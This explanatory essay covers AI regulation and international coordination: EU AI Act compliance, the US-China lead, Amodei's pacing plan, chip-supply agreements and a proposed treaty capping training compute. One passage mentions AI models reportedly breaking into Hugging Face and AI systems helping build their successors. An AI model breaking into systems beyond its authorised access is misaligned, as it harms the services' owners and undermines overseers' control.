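Open weights are harder to control because other people can use the model without the developer's help. The AI Act exempts some open-source developers from documentation duties, but not those whose models pose systemic risk, according to the news site Arab48. If a developer expressly excludes Europe, the Commission treats a European company that builds the model into a product there as responsible for it. This gives banks, hospitals and software companies a strong reason to avoid a model whose developer has done no tests, but it does not deter criminals who have downloaded the weights.

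Many leading open models come from Chinese developers, and Arab48 reports that the Commission sent information requests to Chinese companies too. Refusing to answer could hurt companies with European customers, but not a developer that only wanted to spread its model.

### Comply, evade or exit

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats AI rules as a competition in which governments and companies both act strategically. Governments have to balance regulatory arbitrage, where companies may exploit the weakest rules, against fragmentation, where companies face many conflicting demands because each government tries to prevent arbitrage with its own rules.

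When a government sets a rule, a company can comply with it, evade it or leave the market. If too many companies evade the rule or leave, the government can soften it, extend it across borders or seek common rules with other governments.

Whether a company is better off complying, evading or leaving the market depends on what the rule costs it. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover, a fifth of it from Europe, would face a maximum fine of €600 million under the AI Act. The Future Society put the cost of complying for a 10²⁶ FLOP model at about €1.4 million. With a fine as the only sanction, evasion would save money only if the chance of receiving the maximum was below about one in 430. Leaving Europe would make no sense, because the developer would give up €4 billion a year in turnover.

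The result changes if complying delays a release. A three-month delay could cost the same company up to €1 billion in European sales, more than the maximum fine, so it might prefer to release the model and pay the fine. The Commission's power to take a model off the market is therefore a stronger deterrent than the fine whenever a rule makes developers wait.

So far most leading developers have chosen to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the EU's code of practice. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still binds it, because the code is only one way to show compliance.

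Companies do withhold some AI products from Europe, though mostly because of laws other than safety laws. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) describes a study that found companies had delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language-model releases in Europe compared with the United States. The study attributes this to data protection rules.

The best-known recent case is Apple's new Siri AI. Apple launched it in September 2026 but withheld it from China and from iPhones and iPads in the EU, according to ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri*. An analyst quoted there blames a conflict between Apple's closed systems and EU rules in general. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, as Stan (2026) reports in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. Apple says the law would force it to give rival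 AI systems almost unlimited access to users' devices. The official reply to Reuters was that the decision was Apple's alone, according to iDNES.cz's *Chytřejší Siri s AI se v Evropě zatím odkládá*. Apple still sells its devices in the EU, and Europeans can use Siri AI on a Mac.

Meta did something similar with open weights. Its 2025 licence for Llama 4, which can interpret images, gives no rights to people or companies based in the EU, although they can use products that others build with it. Such a licence stops law-abiding businesses from using the model directly, but it cannot prevent the files from reaching Europe.

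These cases show that companies will withhold a product when a rule threatens their control over a platform or their use of personal data. They are weak evidence about safety law, which has burdened developers much less. A stricter safety law might lead more developers to withhold products from Europe, and Europeans would lose access while the developers kept working on those products elsewhere.

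Safety laws already differ among American states. A developer that discovers a serious incident in January 2027 will generally have 72 hours to report it to New York and 15 days to report it to California, and Illinois will also require an independent audit. The technology industry has asked Congress for a single standard. Countries have no common legislature, so Lancieri and colleagues expect pressure for shared rules among groups of countries with similar interests, and resistance from governments that prefer to set their own.

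## International agreements and the countries that stay outside them

Governments that refuse shared rules can also discourage others from making rules of their own. Opponents of strict AI laws often argue that such laws are pointless because someone abroad will build the dangerous model anyway, or harmful because the builder may be an enemy. They usually mean China rather than a small unregulated jurisdiction.

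### The argument from unregulated rivals

The argument is most persuasive if AI brings great power and the lead is short. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, thought the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". On this view, a law that slowed only American developers would delay dangerous AI by a few months at most. An authoritarian government would then have it first, and Americans would face the same danger with less power to respond. Some supporters of regulation accept this reasoning. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in 2025 that it was "absolutely correct" that China would "just jump ahead" if the United States slowed down.

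However, the argument applies only to rules that slow development. Current safety laws mostly require tests and disclosure, and the estimated cost of complying for a very large model equals a few hours' growth in compute. A country could adopt such laws and keep nearly all of a six-month lead.

Stricter rules would cause longer delays, but the United States has a large advantage over China in compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that this advantage is tenfold and equivalent to a lead of one to two years. Chinese laboratories have made up part of the difference by borrowing from American ones, and they would have less to borrow if American progress slowed.

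Chinese laboratories borrow from American ones, which ChinaTalk calls "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind a leader to save effort. If drafting saves Chinese laboratories about six months, and American laboratories held each new model back for an extra six months, both would lose roughly the same amount of time and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own and probably keep its lead.

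Copying the leader's models may also make it hard to overtake the leader. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese news outlet, Zhang thought copying could keep narrowing the gap but would make it difficult to move ahead. Another report attributes the ban to fear of the White House. Chinese laboratories also do important original work, especially on efficiency, so a slowdown by the leader would only partly slow them.

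The argument is weaker still against a slowdown that both the United States and China accept. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a satirical dialogue in which an opponent of a pause answers each proposal for a mutual, monitored pause as if it meant America pausing alone. But an opponent can reasonably doubt that China would comply, so a mutual slowdown depends on verification.

### Amodei's plan and the reactions to it

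*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed a way to slow AI development despite the rivalry with China. Developers would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei had changed his mind because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

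The plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do so immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

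The lead over China matters most for the middle step. Qian quotes Amodei as accepting that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of those in authoritarian countries. If they slow down any more, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead, so the plan also aims to keep the lead as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. The American rule on remote access followed two months later.

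Hanania's *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman soon endorsed the essay. Trump did not endorse it. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. About two weeks later, he signed the voluntary safety accord with six AI companies.

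China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The criticism has some merit, because the plan would weaken China's position before negotiations began. Fist, Khan and colleagues, however, argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in talks. Both could be true, since chip controls may make China more eager to reach a deal but less willing to trust the country offering it.

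American critics doubt that any deal would hold. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for internationally coordinated pacing of AI development, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* replied that nobody could inspect AI projects across a country as large and closed as China, so an agreement would slow only the United States. This claim is too sweeping, because satellites can already find large Chinese data centres, but the objection is fair for any deal that relies on promises about research.

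### How long a lead would last

The time a leader can gain by slowing down depends on its lead and on its rival's speed. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead. It slows to a fraction *s* of normal speed, and the follower moves at a fraction *f*. Each month the leader makes *s* months of normal progress and the follower makes *f*, so the lead shrinks by *f* − *s*. It lasts

T = L / (f − s).

The observed lead is about 6.5 months, which IFP attributes partly to distillation. If the leader slows to half speed and the follower stays at full speed, the lead lasts 6.5 / 0.5 = 13 months. If the follower also slows, to three-quarters speed, because it depends on the leader's outputs, the lead lasts 6.5 / 0.25 = 26 months.

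The leader keeps making progress during those months, so it delays dangerous models by less than the full period. The delay is

D = (1 − s) × T.

| Leader's speed | Follower's speed | How long the lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.75 | 1 | 26 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 26 months | 13 months |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | No end | Keeps growing |

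If the follower keeps moving at full speed, the delay equals the lead, whether the leader stops or slows only a little. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. With a 6.5-month lead, democracies could not gain even one year unless China also slowed down, because of an agreement, a chip shortage or a lack of American models to copy.

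Nobody has measured *f*, and 0.75 is only an illustration. Moonshot's forecast of slower releases without overseas compute suggests that chip controls could slow a follower considerably. But release dates are a rough measure of progress, and losing chips is different from having less to copy.

The model also assumes that both speeds stay constant. A follower that relies on copying should slow down as it gets closer, because there is less left to copy, and it might never overtake the leader. But if AI systems can greatly speed up AI research, a rival that allows this could accelerate past a leader that does not.

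A single figure for the lead also hides differences between fields. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories are closest to American ones in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. This may be the most worrying field, because such a model could help build its successor or attack other systems. However, ChinaTalk adds about two months to the overall lead to account for models that American laboratories have not released.

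A one-time cut to a leader's compute would delay it without permanently slowing it, provided its compute kept growing afterwards and it still had enough for experiments. If effective compute normally grows 14-fold a year, as earlier estimates imply, halving the leader's compute would set it back ln(2) / ln(14) years, or about three months. A government could therefore halve a leader's compute and use up only about half of a 6.5-month lead.

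### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Qian doubts that the United States would ever decide it was far enough ahead to slow down. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a larger lead how large it had to be, and none had a clear answer. Their policies implied that a larger lead was always better.

Qian's explanation is that people judge the race by more than model capability. They also worry about China's engineers, electricity and data, and about how widely people use Chinese models. If tests show a comfortable American lead, people can start worrying about one of these instead. Qian argues that most of them matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot make up for missing chips. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did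 in 2025.

The evidence for this psychological account is mostly conversations and the tone of public debate. A cautious official could also reply that the lead is hard to measure, with estimates ranging from four to 14 months, and that overestimating it might be disastrous. But Qian identifies a problem with making a slowdown depend on the lead. Unless supporters say in advance how large a lead is enough, they can keep postponing the slowdown to extend the lead. They could base that figure on the length of the planned delay. A one-year delay would use up 12 months of lead if the rival continued at full speed, so a government that wanted to keep three months in reserve would need a 15-month lead.

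### Chips in exchange for safety rules

Governments could try to bring other countries under common rules by controlling the supply of chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works in a similar way. Its members may not export nuclear material to a country that does not accept safeguards monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would set safeguards for frontier developers and check that countries applied them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that complied.

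A country that refused to comply with an international agreement on compute would lose its supply of new chips, and its existing chips would be out of date within a few years. It could regain access by complying. Belfield argues that suppliers would have no reason to export to a "compute haven" that undercut their security and their companies. The agreement would need few active members at first, because the key suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

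To find hidden projects, members would give each chip a unique identity and record every transfer in a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start the registry. Auditors would later check that the chips were where their owners said, and data centres would report how they used the chips. Location checks built into the chips could help confirm where they are.

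Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would rise over time, is meant to exempt small projects. A run of that size would occupy about 19,000 H100s for three months at a third of peak speed. Smuggling could allow larger projects to avoid the rules too. Belfield considered smuggling relatively small in 2024, but Epoch AI's later estimates suggest otherwise.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a related idea, in which data-centre operators would check that a developer had notified its government or an international body before a large training run. Governments could restrict large amounts of compute to certified developers from participating countries. According to the brief, developers could get around some checks by renting data centres in other jurisdictions. Belfield's agreement would make this harder, because those jurisdictions could not import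 the chips.

The United States would be in an awkward position as a founder of such a system, because it has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI and might not meet the standard it wanted to apply to the United Arab Emirates.

### A treaty that caps training

Other proposals would stop frontier development altogether. Miotti and Wasil (2023) drafted a global moratorium on dangerous AI development in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a much more detailed treaty for MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is meant to prevent anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until they can do so safely, which might take decades.

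The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Owners would have to place any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared site that inspectors could monitor.

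Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a country that stayed outside the agreement. They could also stop its developers from renting compute or using AI models over a network. If the country still pursued a banned project, members could impose sanctions, sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters first.

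These penalties are severe because Scher and colleagues believe a single violation could kill everyone. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the NPT came into force. Scher and colleagues reply that the NPT probably kept the number lower than it would have been. That is a good defence of the NPT, but their own treaty would have to prevent every such failure.

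The treaty would also restrict research. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single H100 after about two and a half years to give the same protection. Members would therefore ban research into training general AI more efficiently. They would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The ban would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people with ordinary computers could break it.

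### How small a project could escape notice

Scher and colleagues estimate how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes. The table also shows how much computation each cluster could do at half its peak speed, the rate they assume.

| H100-equivalents | How easily governments could find it | FLOP in a year | Time to reach the 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 × 10²⁷ | 3 hours |
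| 10,000 | Probably easily | 3 × 10²⁶ | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 3 × 10²⁵ | 12 days |
| 100 | Perhaps with great difficulty | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring | 5 × 10²³ | 2 years |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's cap about thirtyfold in a year. It could match GPT-4's training run in about eight months, but would need 16 years to match Grok 4's. The treaty would be much better at stopping a secret attempt to pass today's frontier than at enforcing its own cap, and the difference would matter more as algorithms improved.

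Governments would have to combine several kinds of evidence to find hidden data centres. Satellites can detect heat, and suppliers of cooling or electrical equipment know where they sent it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues also suggest checking building designs for hidden rooms, but they warn that inspectors would struggle to find a well-guarded data centre under water. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI chips apart from other computers, whose power use could disguise a training run, and away from military bases, where inspectors might see secrets.

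War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on inspections to verify a ban on nuclear tests in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, so they settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. The article warns that better monitoring of AI would also reveal more about each side's technology. It considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. A country might reject even that if it expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance.

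MIRI's draft agreement allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, but each needs approval from an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. Each would also use its own spies and satellites, so a refusal would at least arouse suspicion.

Current technology is not ready for a strict agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree about whether checks built into chips could work between rival states. Optimists think putting them into production would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible. Jeremie Harris, whose company Gladstone AI has assessed AI risks for the US government, expects a serious accident to make Trump and Xi negotiate before the technology is ready. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump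 and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Harris also says a formal treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to ratify it.

### A small haven and a major power

A small haven is vulnerable because it has to import its chips. If the main suppliers agreed to stop selling to it, it could keep its laws but would soon fall behind. The suppliers would not need China's consent as long as China had few chips to export. A country that halted its own AI development could also refuse to export chips to havens. For example, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban both new AI computing capacity in the United States and related exports, according to the Washington Free Beacon.

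This pressure works best while frontier AI keeps advancing. If an agreement capped training, a country outside it could stay ahead for years with the chips it already had. Suppliers would therefore have to agree on conditions before shipping chips, build in a way to switch them off, or be willing to use force later.

China is a much harder case. It has about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% for the United States, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). It also makes some of its own chips and has nuclear weapons, so other countries can slow it but cannot safely force it to stop. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Lin Feng that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware could sustain long training runs. If it can and production grows, China could also supply havens that the United States has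 cut off.

MIRI's treaty puts the United States and China in charge together. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two countries also enforced the pause elsewhere. Belfield expects China to stay out of the agency, so the system could restrain the United Arab Emirates but not China, the country that most worries Washington.

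### Who would control the supply

Control over chips would give a few countries power over everyone else's AI development. Belfield accepts that critics could call the chip agreement arrogant and unfair, as they have called the NPT, because it would let some countries decide which others could have a dangerous technology. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates might resent losing access to chips they had the money to buy. The Korea Times notes that many middle powers want a say in AI standards but lack the compute to build rival models.

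The suppliers would also have a conflict of interest. The United States is home to most frontier developers, so when it denies chips to a rival for safety reasons, its own companies gain. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also describes a narrow window for democracies to pull ahead. These may be good arguments for restricting chips, but a country denied them has little reason to see the restrictions as neutral safety rules.

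MIRI's treaty would concentrate power even more. The United States and China could amend it without a vote by the other members. They would also judge whether an attack on a data centre had been justified, and because they would decide by consensus, either could block a ruling against itself. A small country might reasonably ask what would protect it from an attack on a harmless data centre.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse powers to monitor computing and track researchers. They answer that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely soon and that its makers could control it. They suggest narrow powers, openness and shared control as safeguards, but the council they propose would give most countries no share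 in that control.

Companies could also gain too much power. The Dossier predicts that the AI employees who called for pacing would end up on the committees that enforced it. Fist and colleagues support preparing for pacing but want to avoid a new regulator that a few companies could use to entrench themselves. The danger is greatest if regulators depend on the largest developers for expertise and those developers help write rules that newcomers cannot meet.

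Belfield's agency would have a duty to promote access to AI and share its benefits, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. That would give countries without a chip industry something in return for accepting inspections. They would have more reason to trust the arrangement if the United States had to accept the same inspections and faced the same penalty for refusing, but no other supplier could cut off the United States' access to chips.
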